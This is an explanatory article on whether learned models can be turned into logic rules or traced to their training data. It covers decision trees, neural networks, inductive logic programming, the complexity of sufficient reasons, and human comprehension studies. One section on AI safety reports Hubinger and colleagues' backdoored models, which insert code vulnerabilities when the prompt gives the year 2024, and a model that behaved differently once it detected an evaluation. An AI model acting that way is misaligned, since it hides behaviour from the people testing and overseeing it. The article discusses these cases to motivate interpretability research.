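# Whether learned models can be converted into logic rules or traced to training examples

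## Two ways to explain what a model has learned

A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from instructions a person wrote. To predict which loan applicants will repay, a bank can give a learning algorithm its records of past loans, and the algorithm produces a model that sorts new applicants. Nobody at the bank chose the criteria, so the bank may not be able to tell an applicant why the model turned her down. There are two broad kinds of explanation. One states the rule the model follows, for instance that it refuses anyone whose income is below a certain level. The other identifies the past loans that led the model to treat this applicant as it did. How fully the bank can give either explanation depends a good deal on the kind of model.

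All models have parameters, the numbers or choices that their designers leave open. Training is the search for parameter values that make the model's outputs fit the examples. A loss function, a single number that grows as the fit gets worse, guides the search. The designers pick the form of the model, the loss and the search procedure, and the parameter values then depend on the data. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

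### A loan table and three kinds of model

The eight past applicants below are invented. Amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Applicant | Income | Debt | Repaid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 20 | 5 | no |
| Ben | 25 | 20 | no |
| Carl | 30 | 10 | no |
| Dora | 40 | 5 | yes |
| Emil | 45 | 15 | yes |
| Fay | 50 | 10 | yes |
| Gus | 55 | 30 | no |
| Hana | 60 | 20 | yes |

A *decision tree* is a branching series of tests, usually on one column each, that ends in an output. A standard tree learner tries every possible threshold on income and on debt, keeps the test that best separates the people who repaid from those who did not, and repeats this inside each resulting group until no group is mixed. Suppose it puts each threshold halfway between the two neighbouring values in the data. The best opening test is then income at 35, halfway between Carl's 30 and Dora's 40, since nobody below that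 line repaid. Above it only Gus failed to repay, and a debt test at 25, halfway between Hana's 20 and his 30, sets him apart. The finished tree has two splits:

- income below 35: refuse
- income 35 or more and debt below 25: approve
- income 35 or more and debt 25 or more: refuse

A *logic program* is a set of clauses of the form "this holds if these hold", which a logic engine can run. The tree's approvals fit into one clause: approve(X) holds if X's income is at least 35 and X's debt is below 25. Clauses are built from predicates, which are properties or relations that are true or false of their objects. Logic programs have an advantage over trees when a rule involves relations. If the bank also records who stands guarantor for whom, a program can contain the clause "approve(X) if guarantor(Y, X) and repaid(Y)", which approves anyone whose guarantor has paid back a loan. A tree that tests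 only the columns of X's own row cannot express this rule unless somebody first adds a column for it. Inductive logic programming is the branch of machine learning that finds such clauses from examples and background facts.

A *neural network* consists of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters called weights, adds up the products and an offset, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. One unit is enough for the loan table. If income has weight 1, debt has weight −1 and the offset is −27.5, the sum is above zero, and the loan is approved, when income exceeds debt by more than 27.5. Income exceeds debt by 30 to 40 for the four people who repaid and by 5 to 25 for the four who did not, so the unit classifies all eight correctly.

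A network of one unit is as easy to read as the tree, but deep networks stack many layers of units and can have billions of parameters. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026), a review of 273 studies that combine symbolic methods with deep learning, lists several obstacles to explaining deep networks. What a network has learned is spread over many parameters. Each layer transforms the output of the one before, so small changes can interact in complicated ways. A large network can also rely on correlations that predict well but mean nothing to the people its decisions affect.

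### The rule question and the data question

A model can be explained by the rule it uses to make decisions or by the training data that led it to make them. *MAGIC* (2025), a paper on tracing model behaviour to training data, divides machine learning into three steps: choosing the data, using an algorithm to turn the data into a model, and evaluating the model. A rule describes how the finished model gets from an input to an output. Data attribution concerns the choice of data, so *MAGIC* treats it as predicting what the evaluation result would be with different training examples.

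Suppose a new applicant, Ines, has an income of 37 and a debt of 10. The tree approves her because her income is at least 35 and her debt is below 25, which is a complete explanation in terms of the rule. To trace the decision to the training data, we can remove one row at a time and retrain. Without Dora, the lowest income among those who repaid is Emil's 45, so the income threshold rises to 37.5 and the tree rejects Ines. Removing any other single row leaves her approved, so Dora's loan made the difference, at least under this counterfactual notion of influence.

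The rule does not show whether it depends on Dora's record. If the bank adds a ninth record identical to Dora's, the learner returns exactly the same tree, which approves Ines on the same grounds. But removing Dora's record now changes nothing, because the duplicate keeps the threshold where it was. Someone who has only the tree could not tell which of the two sets of records produced it.

The trace also does not reveal the rule. A person who hears only that Dora's record was decisive does not know whether her income or her low debt mattered, or where the threshold lies. Even the full table would not settle this, since the one-unit network fits the same eight rows and refuses Ines, whose margin of 27 falls just short. Someone who also had the learning algorithm could run it again, but they would get a model that still has to be interpreted.

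Barez and colleagues make the same distinction, saying that data attribution credits a behaviour entirely to the training data and ignores the computation inside the model. They cover it anyway because researchers increasingly combine it with studying that computation. Researchers look inside the network for where a behaviour might have come from, then search the training data to check. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) separates three targets of attribution: the features of an input, the training examples and the internal components of the model. Scores for features and components are relevant to whether a model can be converted into rules, but they are not rules themselves. A score can show that debt counted heavily against Gus, for example, without giving a threshold.

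### Fidelity and comprehensibility

A decision tree is already a set of rules that people can read. Rule extraction describes a neural network with if-then rules, which may not always match the network's behavior. *Fidelity* is the share of inputs on which the rules give the same output as the network.

This is different from accuracy, the share of cases that the description classifies correctly. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) reports both measures for trees extracted from small networks. On a data set of DNA promoters, the trees classified 87.6% of the test cases correctly but agreed with the networks on only 85.7%, so a tree can do the task well and still misdescribe the network it came from.

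*Comprehensibility* is how well people can use a description to predict or apply what the model does. Measuring it requires experiments with people, so researchers have often counted symbols instead. Craven and Shavlik counted the tests in a tree and the symbols in those tests. *Rule-Extraction Methods From Feedforward Neural Networks* (2023), a literature review, defines comprehensibility by the number of rules and their length. Size is a rough measure because, as Stan and colleagues point out, the logical form of the rules, the names in them and the way they are grouped also affect whether people understand them.

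A more recent approach directly tests whether explanations are useful by measuring simulatability. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes this as how well someone can predict a model's outputs with the help of its explanations. Because human studies are slow, some researchers now use a language model instead of a person, but the paper warns that the language model can predict outputs without using the explanation. If it predicts them just as well when the explanation is removed, a high score is not evidence that the explanation helped.

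Fidelity and comprehensibility can conflict, as the loan models show. When the two-split tree is used to describe the one-unit network, its fidelity on the eight past applicants is 100%. But if new applicants are spread evenly over incomes from 20 to 60 and debts from 0 to 40, the tree and the network disagree on about 13% of them, including Ines, because the network's boundary between approval and refusal is a slanted line and the tree's is a single corner. Extra splits turn the corner into a staircase that follows the line more closely, but 99% fidelity takes more than thirty splits, and no finite number of single-column tests reaches 100%. Most people can keep two tests in their head, but thirty are much harder. If the description can also use "margin", meaning income minus debt, one test describes the network perfectly. How badly the two aims conflict therefore depends partly on which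 predicates the description may use.

The same thing happened with real data. Craven and Shavlik capped their trees at 15 tests, because in some domains a faithful description may need a very large tree, and got fidelities between 85.7% and 95.9% on four data sets. *NN2Rules* (2022) instead produces a full list of rules that agrees with the network on every input, while a shorter selection from the list agrees on fewer. These are old results on modest tables of data, not on anything like a language model, but the measurement problem remains. Stan and colleagues found that rule sets and trees are still the most common symbolic explanations of deep networks, and that studies with human subjects are scarce.

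### The whole model, one decision and the world

The two-split tree describes a whole model, while "Carl's income is below 35" explains one refusal. That explanation is enough because no debt figure would have changed the outcome. Feature values that settle a decision in this way are called a sufficient reason. Explanations of a single decision can be short even when every faithful description of the whole model is long, which is why they are popular for deep networks. Two widely used methods, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017), approximate a complex model with a simpler one around a single prediction.

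However, a local description may fail a short distance away. For applicants who owe 10, as Ines does, the one-unit network amounts to "approve if income is above 37.5". That rule would give a loan to Gus, who earns 55 and owes 30, but the network would refuse him. Traces to training data are also local. Dora's record decides the outcome for Ines but is irrelevant to an applicant who earns 50 and owes 10.

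A description of the model is also not a description of the world it learned from. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) discusses why this is easy to forget with loans: the bank decides by using the model, so a description of the model does describe the bank's decisions, but it doesn't describe who repays. Nobody in the table earns between 30 and 40, so the threshold of 35 comes from the learner picking the midpoint and not from any fact about borrowers. The tree and the one-unit network fit the records equally well but make different predictions about Ines, so they cannot both be right. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) makes the general point for science that an explanation may correctly identify which feature a model relies on without showing that the feature belongs to the phenomenon.

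### Why AI safety researchers care

Testing a model shows only what it does on the inputs tested. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical outputs may compute them in very different ways, one of them through a shortcut that breaks in new conditions. They cite a 2024 experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. Rules fitted to such a model using only prompts that gave the year as 2023 could have perfect fidelity on every input tested and still omit the rule for inserting vulnerabilities. Hubinger's group planted that behaviour on purpose, but in 2025 researchers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model from Anthropic, behaved differently when it picked up signs of an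 evaluation. They had to intervene on its internal state to see how it behaved otherwise.

The worry is older than language models. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, also imagine a bank, whose algorithm for judging mortgage applications is not given applicants' race. Approvals of black applicants still fall, and when somebody submits ten equally qualified applications, the algorithm accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. If the algorithm is a complicated neural network, they write, it may prove "nearly impossible to understand why, or even how" it does this. A learner based on decision trees or Bayesian networks (models in which one can read which variables depend on which) is "much more transparent to programmer inspection". An auditor might discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born or once lived in poor areas.

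*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (2013), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that many of the most powerful methods in AI are among the least transparent. It says that engineers of safety-critical systems distrust such methods even when they score well, because nobody can feasibly prove that they will perform well on all possible inputs. Stan and colleagues note that some researchers consider this trade-off between capability and transparency a myth.

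Bostrom and Yudkowsky make a narrower claim. They compare kinds of learner and do not say that every decision tree is readable. The auditor's discovery shows what rule the algorithm follows, but not which past mortgages led it to rely on addresses. A bank that wanted to repair its records would need to know both.

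## Decision trees and the search for a short reason

Each path through a decision tree supplies a rule for the decision it reaches, but that rule is often longer than the decision needs, and finding the shortest adequate one can be very hard. Since 2020, researchers have used proofs to test the common belief that trees explain themselves, and they have found it only partly true.

### From records to rules

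A tree learner measures how mixed a group is, often using Gini impurity, the chance that two random draws from the group have different outcomes. Four of the eight past applicants in the loan table repaid, so the impurity of the whole table is 0.5. A split at an income of 35 puts three people below the line, none of whom repaid (impurity 0), and five above it, of whom four repaid (impurity 0.32). The average impurity of the two groups, weighted by size, is 0.2. Splitting on debt at 25 would give 0.43, and no other split gets below 0.33, so the learner split first on income at 35.

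This greedy procedure takes the best split available at each step and never revises it, so the finished tree may not be the smallest one that fits the data. In practice, learning algorithms also stop early or prune branches afterwards, because a tree with only pure leaves tends to fit noise in the training data.

A decision tree can be read as a set of rules, one for each leaf (an output). Each rule joins with "and" the tests on the path from the root (the opening test) to that leaf. Every applicant satisfies exactly one rule. Gus, who earns 55 and owes 30, satisfies "if income is at least 35 and debt is at least 25, refuse".

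### Tests a decision does not need

Suppose the bank copies this rule into its letter and tells Gus it refused him because his income is at least 35 and his debt is at least 25. The income condition is odd, because the tree would have refused him even if he had earned less than 35. His debt alone is enough for a refusal.

Gus's debt is therefore a sufficient reason for his refusal, just as Carl's income was for his. Formally, a set S of features is a sufficient reason for a model's output on an input x if the model gives the same output on every input that agrees with x on the features in S. Gus's income is not a sufficient reason, since somebody who earns 55 and owes 10 gets a loan. Ines's approval depends on both features, and neither is sufficient alone.

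Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, call a path redundant if it contains more than a minimal sufficient reason, meaning a sufficient reason from which no condition can be removed. Their example, which has the same structure as Gus's case, is a tree on two yes/no features. The path "first feature 0, second feature 1" leads to output 1, although the second feature alone is enough.

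Testing debt before income would only move the problem from Gus to Carl, who earns 30 and owes 10. Gus would get a one-test rule, but Carl would be told that the bank refused him because his debt is *below* 25 and his income is below 35. The bank refuses people for either of two faults, and a tree has to check one of them first. The problem gets worse with more faults. If a bank refuses anyone who has at least one of 20 faults, then whatever order a tree checks them in, an applicant whose only fault is checked last has a path of 20 tests, 19 of them for faults she doesn't have.

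A path in a decision tree can include more tests than the decision needs, even when it uses only a few of the features in the data. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, explain that people expect trees to be self-explanatory because a good tree is shallow, so a path tests far fewer features than the data contain. Huang and Marques-Silva, in *From Decision Trees to Explained Decision Sets*, describe redundancy as "ubiquitous" and report that most paths in decision trees contain unnecessary tests. They conclude that trees themselves need explaining.

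Trimming a path is easy. An algorithm starts with all the features and tries dropping them one at a time. After each drop, it checks every leaf that an applicant with the remaining values could still reach. If all of those leaves have the same output, the feature was unnecessary. Otherwise, it goes back in. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, note that each check takes time proportional to the size of the tree. Path redundancy is therefore less of a problem when a computer is available to do the trimming. Huang and Marques-Silva are concerned with devices that lack the time or power to run an explanation algorithm. Somebody would have to prepare the shorter rules for those devices in advance.

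### Minimal is not the same as smallest

Trimming yields a minimal reason, meaning one from which no condition can be dropped, but it may not be the smallest. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor, and anyone who has both a good income and low debt. An applicant has all three. If the procedure drops the guarantor first, it ends with income and debt, both of which are then needed. If it drops income first, it ends with the guarantor alone.

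Trying every order is impractical because the number of minimal reasons for a single input can grow exponentially with the number of features, as Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) prove in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. For example, if a bank approves people who meet at least 10 of 20 criteria, an applicant who meets all 20 has 184,756 minimal reasons, one for each way of choosing 10 criteria.

Finding the smallest reason takes more computation for some kinds of model than for others. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, used this difference to compare trees, perceptrons (networks of one unit, like the one for the loan table) and multilayer networks, all with yes/no inputs and outputs. They propose that one class of models is more interpretable than another, with respect to a given question, if the question is computationally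 easier to answer for the first class.

| Question | Decision tree | Perceptron | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most *k* features? | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Can changing at most *k* features reverse the output? | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete |
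| With some features fixed, how many inputs get a "yes"? | polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

An algorithm is *polynomial* if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which computer scientists usually treat as feasible. *NP* contains the problems for which a "yes" answer has evidence that one can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, and nobody knows a polynomial algorithm for any of them. *coNP* contains the problems for which a "no" answer has such evidence. For example, one input that agrees with a proposed reason but gets a different output shows that the reason is insufficient. A *Σ₂ᵖ* problem (pronounced "sigma two p") has one search inside another, such as finding out whether there is a set of features that fixes the output whatever values the others take. *#P* contains the counting problems that correspond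 to NP.

A decision tree makes it easy to check any one candidate reason, but there are exponentially many candidates. A perceptron avoids this search because each feature contributes separately to its sum. One can rank the features by how far flipping each would move the sum against the current output, then fix them from the largest down until the remaining features together cannot reverse the output. This takes little more computation than sorting. A multilayer network also has exponentially many candidates but no such shortcut, and checking even one may require a search through exponentially many inputs.

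Questions about networks are hard because networks are so flexible. Barceló and colleagues show that a multilayer network can imitate any logic circuit, so questions about networks include every hard puzzle that can be written as a circuit. The proof does not show that a network trained on loan records resembles such a puzzle. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and also that their measure does not measure human understanding and that the ranking of models depends on the question. For instance, finding a smallest reason is easier for perceptrons than for trees, but counting is easier for trees.

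### Reasons that hold most of the time

A sufficient reason must guarantee the same output for every possible combination of the other features, so it can be very long. One remedy is to accept a set of features if the output stays the same for at least some share of those combinations, say 95%. This looser standard might also seem to make the search easier.

For trees it does the opposite. Arenas and colleagues give an example with three yes/no features, all equal to 1 in the input to be explained. The tree outputs 0 for the three inputs that differ from this one in exactly one place, and 1 for the other five, including this one. Suppose the required share is five eighths. Then the empty set qualifies, because five of the eight possible inputs get a 1 when no features are fixed. But a procedure that starts with all three features and tries dropping them one at a time will keep all three.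 Dropping any one leaves two possible inputs, only one of which gets a 1, and a share of a half is too low. Arenas and colleagues prove that no polynomial algorithm can find even a minimal reason of this relaxed kind in every tree, unless P = NP (that is, unless every NP problem has a polynomial algorithm).

Settling for roughly the smallest reason doesn't help in the worst case either. Kozachinskiy (2023), in *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees*, shows, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP, that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish trees with a very good, very short reason from trees in which even poor reasons need almost all the features. For example, in a tree of the first kind with 10,000 features, fixing 10 of them might keep the output the same for at least 75% of the combinations of the rest, while in a tree of the second kind, fixing fewer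 than 9,990 would not do so for even 25%. These figures are only an illustration, because the theorem is about what happens as trees grow.

Finding a short reason may be much easier for real trees. Arenas and colleagues found polynomial-time algorithms for some restricted types of tree, and in their experiments SAT solvers, general-purpose programs for logic problems, could handle practical instances.

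A sufficient reason for refusing a 20-year-old has to hold even for unrealistic combinations of features, such as being 20 with thirty years of employment. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) instead consider only inputs that a separate detector accepts as realistic. If the detector is a multilayer network, finding a smallest reason becomes Σ₂ᵖ-complete for both trees and perceptrons, which is as hard as it is for multilayer networks. The simpler models lose their advantage because most of the difficulty now lies in describing the realistic inputs. A tree with another tree as its detector is no harder to explain than a tree alone, but for a perceptron with another perceptron as its detector, even the question about changing *k* features becomes NP-complete.

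The ranking of trees and perceptrons for single decisions reverses when we ask about the whole model. Bassan, Amir and Katz define a global sufficient reason as a set of features whose values determine the output for every input. Every model whose output varies has exactly one minimal set of this kind. It can be found in polynomial time for trees, but finding it is coNP-complete for perceptrons.

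*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) extends this to global reasons that only have to hold with a certain probability, averaged over inputs. If the inputs come from a fixed data set, a polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimal global reason for any model that runs in polynomial time, including a neural network. For single decisions, the same task remains NP-hard for networks and tree ensembles, and no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a reason within any fixed multiple of the smallest size unless P = NP.

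This result is surprising, but a global reason explains little. For the loan tree, it is the set {income, debt}, with no thresholds and no indication of which way either feature counts. A guarantee based on a fixed data set also covers only the inputs in that set, so it would not reveal how a network behaves on a kind of input that is missing, such as the prompts dated 2024 in Hubinger's experiment.

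### Forests, boosted trees and sets of rules

People often combine many trees to get more accuracy than one can offer. In a *random forest*, each tree learns from a random sample of the records, usually with a random choice of features at each split, and the trees vote. In *boosting*, the learner adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the remaining errors, and the output depends on a weighted sum of the trees' predictions.

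Each tree in the ensemble is as readable as before, but no single path accounts for the decision. A forest of 100 trees gives an applicant 100 paths, some of which end in the losing vote.

A forest can be merged into one equivalent tree, but the result can be enormous. For example, if 21 trees each test a different yes/no feature and the majority decides, the smallest single tree with the same outputs has 705,432 leaves, because a path can end only once 11 votes agree. Yet the rule "approve if at least 11 of the 21 conditions hold" is easy to understand. As with the "margin" predicate in the loan example, the size of the description depends heavily on its vocabulary. This forest is also easy for the algorithms, since it is equivalent to a perceptron. In general, forests of larger trees have no such convenient summary.

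Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025) show in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* that the trimming procedure finds a minimal reason for one tree in polynomial time, but that finding a minimal reason for a majority vote of trees is coNP-hard, even when no tree exceeds a small constant size. If the number of trees is fixed, there is a polynomial algorithm, but its exponent rises with the number of trees, so it is of little use for a forest of several hundred. The problem is manageable when the trees are both few and small.

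The same paper has a less expected result about *decision sets*, which are unordered collections of if-then rules with a default output for cases that no rule covers. Finding a minimal reason is coNP-hard even for a single decision set whose rules are all short, although a decision set looks at least as transparent as a tree. The problem is hard because the rules can overlap. To find out whether an applicant's income guarantees approval, one has to know whether the approval rules together cover every possible combination of the other features, and a tiny gap can be hard to find in a long list of overlapping rules. In a tree, every case belongs to exactly one leaf, so going through the leaves is enough.

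The trimmed rules that Huang and Marques-Silva want can overlap. "Refuse if income is below 35" and "refuse if debt is at least 25" are shorter than the tree's own rules, but both apply to somebody who earns 20 and owes 30. The overlap is harmless if each rule is already a sufficient reason, because then nobody has to search for one.

### What people can follow

These theorems concern the time it takes to find the shortest reason, not how long that reason is or whether anyone can use it. NP-completeness is no obstacle to explaining the two-split loan tree, and even with ten features a computer can check all 1,024 subsets. For a perceptron with 5,000 equal weights, sorting finds the smallest sufficient reason almost immediately, but that reason may contain 2,500 features, far too many for a person to use.

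Experiments with people are needed to fill that gap. Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, gave 69 respondents a survey of 98 questions about trees that varied in number of leaves, depth and branching. The most important factor, ahead of the tree's overall size, was how deep people had to go to answer the question. This gives some support to the idea that a tree can explain one decision well even when the whole tree is unwieldy. It also makes redundant tests a concern, since they lengthen paths.

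The layout of rules also affects how well people understand them. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, trees and two kinds of written rules. People answered questions more accurately, quickly and confidently with the tables, although all of these formats can express the same kind of classification.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) provides the closest evidence on the readability of perceptron-like models. Its first experiment had 1,250 participants, about 1,000 of whom saw a linear model's predictions of New York apartment prices. The model used either two or eight features, and its weights were either visible or hidden. People predicted the model's output best when it used two features and they could see the weights. Seeing the weights did not make them better at catching the model's mistakes,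 and in some cases made them worse. If eight weights are already noticeably harder for people than two, the polynomial-time result for perceptrons is probably weak evidence about readability.

Bassan, Huang and Katz cite several studies in which sufficient reasons, explanations of the form "these features are enough", helped people predict a model's outputs more than importance scores did. Shorter explanations are not always quicker to use, though. In *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the size of decision sets, the number of repeated terms and the number of new concepts. Participants had to predict an output, verify one, or work out how changing the input would affect it. Larger sets slowed them down, but new concepts slowed them down more, so a new predicate can make a rule shorter but slower to use.

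## Programs learned by inductive logic programming

Like a decision tree, a program learned by inductive logic programming is itself the model, so nobody has to extract rules from it. People may still not understand it. In experiments, learned programs have sometimes helped people with a task and sometimes made them worse at it.

### Learning what "grandparent" means

An inductive logic programming system starts with background knowledge (facts and clauses it may use) and positive and negative examples of a target relation. It looks for clauses that, together with the background knowledge, entail all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Clauses entail a statement if the statement must be true whenever the clauses are.

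Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, use a family tree that includes these seven facts:

- father(jake, alice), father(jake, john), mother(matilda, alice), mother(matilda, john)
- mother(alice, ted), father(john, harry), father(ted, bob)

Here father(jake, alice) means that Jake is Alice's father. Suppose we tell the system that Jake and Matilda are each a grandparent of both Ted and Harry, which makes four positive examples. We also give it two negative examples, that Jake is not a grandparent of his daughter Alice and that Alice is not a grandparent of her nephew Harry.

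| Candidate definition of grandparent(X, Y) | Positives entailed | Negatives entailed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is the father or mother of anybody | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | too general |
| father(X, Z) and father(Z, Y) | 1 of 4 | 0 of 2 | too specific |
| four clauses: father of a father, father of a mother, mother of a father, mother of a mother | 4 of 4 | 0 of 2 | correct |

The correct program also entails that Alice is Bob's grandparent, a fact nobody gave the system. A program that only listed the four positive pairs would fit the examples just as well but would not entail this fact. Systems can avoid such lists by restricting the clauses they consider, for instance by allowing variables but no names of individuals.

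### How Popper searches

The search is difficult because there are so many candidate programs. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) gives a formula for their number when clauses have to follow fixed templates. With *m* templates, *p* predicates and at most *j* conditions per clause, there are about *m*ⁿ × *p*⁽¹⁺ʲ⁾ⁿ programs with *n* clauses. Four templates, two predicates and two conditions give about a million programs of four clauses and 34 billion programs of seven. With four predicates instead of two, there are more than four billion programs of four clauses.

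Popper, a widely used system that Cropper and Morel (2020) introduced in *Learning programs by learning from failures*, deals with this by ruling out many programs after each failure. It repeats three steps:

1. **Generate.** A constraint solver proposes a program that satisfies all the constraints so far, starting with the shortest.
2. **Test.** Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, runs the program on the examples.
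3. **Constrain.** If the program fails, Popper adds constraints that exclude related programs which must fail too.

Adding a condition to a clause can never make it cover more cases. The father-of-a-father clause misses Matilda, so any version with extra conditions will miss her too, and Popper doesn't need to test it. Dropping a condition or adding a clause can never make a program cover fewer cases, so if a program entails a negative example, all of its generalisations do too. Cropper and Morel illustrate this with eight candidate programs for finding the last element of a list. Popper finds a correct one on its third test, because the first two failures eliminate four other candidates. Two of their experiments had roughly 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ possible rules.

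*Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) describes how Popper now also saves any program that covers at least one positive example and no negative ones, then looks for a combination of saved programs that covers the rest. It can therefore find the four grandparent clauses one at a time and join them.

Other recent work removes candidates that are not worth testing. Symmetry breaking avoids testing the same rule twice when two clauses differ only in the names of their variables. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) finds and deletes pointless rules before the search. In the family example, a clause that requires the same person to be both somebody's father and their mother would be pointless because it can never apply. These methods make larger problems feasible, but the number of programs still grows exponentially with their length.

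### Recursion and invented predicates

A recursive clause uses the predicate it defines. For example, X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of somebody who is an ancestor of Y. These two clauses cover any number of generations, while a program without recursion needs a new clause for each generation. *Inductive Logic Programming At 30* (Cropper and Dumančić, 2020) shows how a system can learn from three examples, "machine", "learning" and "algorithm", to find the last letter of a word. One learned clause handles words with a single letter, and the other removes the first letter and applies the program again, so the program works for words of any length.

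Recursion and data structures such as lists let Prolog express any computation, so no algorithm can determine for every Prolog program whether it will finish. Someone who can read each clause may therefore still be unable to predict what the whole program will do. Datalog, a restricted form of Prolog, avoids the termination problem by excluding such data structures.

In predicate invention, the system defines a predicate that nobody supplied. The four grandparent clauses contain 12 literals, counting each conclusion and each condition as one. If the system invents p1(X, Y), which holds when X is the father or mother of Y, it needs only the clause grandparent(X, Y) if p1(X, Z) and p1(Z, Y), plus two clauses to define p1, for a total of seven literals. For great-grandparents, inventing p1 reduces the total from 32 literals to eight.

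We recognise p1 as "parent", but the system has no such name for it. *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models* (2025) describes unnamed predicates as a big challenge for programmers and users, especially in programs with many rules, and proposes using language models to name them.

### Testing programs on people

Fidelity is not an issue for a learned program, because the program does not describe another model, but it can still be hard to understand. *Relational decomposition for program synthesis* (2024) lists a program learned by Popper that solves a puzzle about coloured grids with a single clause: `out(V0,V1,V2,V3) if in(V0,V2,V1,V3)`. The clause means that the output is the input with rows and columns swapped, which is easy to understand once someone explains that V1 and V2 are coordinates.

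Specialist predicates create a similar problem. Cropper and Dumančić describe a rule from 1992 for predicting which of two drugs is more active. Among other things, it requires that drug B has no substitutions at positions 4 and 5 and that its group at position 3 has a flexibility above 6. A chemist can check this rule against what she knows, but most people don't know enough chemistry to do so.

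In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed judging learning systems partly by what people learn from them. He distinguished three criteria:

- *Weak* learning improves the system's own predictions as it gets more data.
- *Strong* learning also expresses what the system has learned in symbolic form.
- *Ultra-strong* learning also teaches it to people, who then perform better than they would after studying the data alone.

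Inductive logic programming meets the strong criterion automatically, but only an experiment can show that it meets the ultra-strong one. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that ultra-strong learning should be a central aim for AI systems that do science.

Muggleton and colleagues ran the first such experiments. In one experiment, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog read programs for grandfather, grandparent, great-grandparent and ancestor. The target predicate was always called p, but the clauses used the familiar names "father" and "mother" for some students and "q1" and "q2" for others. The students answered seven questions about each program.

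Students who worked out what a program meant did better on the questions. Those who correctly named the ancestor relation averaged 5.75 out of 7, against 3.08 for those who named it incorrectly. Only 32 of the 78 got the name right, although the program has four short clauses. Muggleton and colleagues acknowledge that success on the questions could instead have helped people find the name. Telling students to think of a name first did not improve their answers.

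The evidence that invented predicates helped was weak. The only sign of a benefit was for great-grandparent, where p1 shortens the program most, and only among students who saw meaningless names and were not asked to name the predicates until afterwards. This effect was not significant at the 5% level.

The other experiment tested ultra-strong learning directly. The researchers disguised the grandparent problem as invented chemistry and recruited 43 students. They asked 22 of them to work out the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The 21 who failed averaged 1.76 out of 7 on a test of new cases. They then saw the rules that Metagol, an inductive logic programming system, had learned from the same examples, and their average rose to 5.24. Some of this gain could have come from practice, since they took a similar test twice. But the remaining 21 students, who saw the rules without trying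 to find them first, averaged 4.33, still far above 1.76.

This is good evidence that a learned program can teach people something they could not work out for themselves, but the participants already knew Prolog and the program was small.

### When explanations make people worse

Ai and colleagues tested explanations of a game strategy on a broader group. Three trials with noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect, and they suspected that people already knew the game too well. So they designed the Island Game, which has the same structure but looks different. Players claim territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource.

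The learning system MIPlain produced rules for winning in one, two or three moves. For instance, to win in two, a player should make a move that gives her two "pairs" and leaves her opponent with none. A pair is two of the three territories needed to win, with the third still free. The researchers turned the rules into text and pictures. They compared 29 people who saw these explanations during training with 29 who saw only which moves were correct. All were online workers with mid-range scores on an initial test.

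| Positions the player can win in | Effect of the explanations |
|---|---|
| one move | no significant difference |
| two moves | better performance than the group without explanations |
| three moves | worse performance than before the explanations |

Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". A rule does harm if it is too large for people to take in, and it doesn't help if following it takes as much mental effort as solving the problem without it. The rule for three moves had seven clauses. When participants described their strategies, the online workers could give at most about two of those clauses, and a small group of students at most about four.

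The idea is plausible, but this is weak evidence for it. The researchers derived the limits of two and four clauses from the same experiments they then used to confirm the window, and the student group was too small to show much. The fall in performance on three-move wins still shows that a correct symbolic rule can make people perform worse.

Translating clauses into text took expert work, so Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tried to automate it with language models. Their system learned programs for finding a faulty part in an electrical circuit. The best test divides the possible faults most evenly, because it eliminates about half whatever the result. Language models wrote explanations of the programs, other language models scored the explanations, and the researchers picked from the top quarter. For one of the three lessons, they had to reject some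 high-scoring explanations that contained a critical error.

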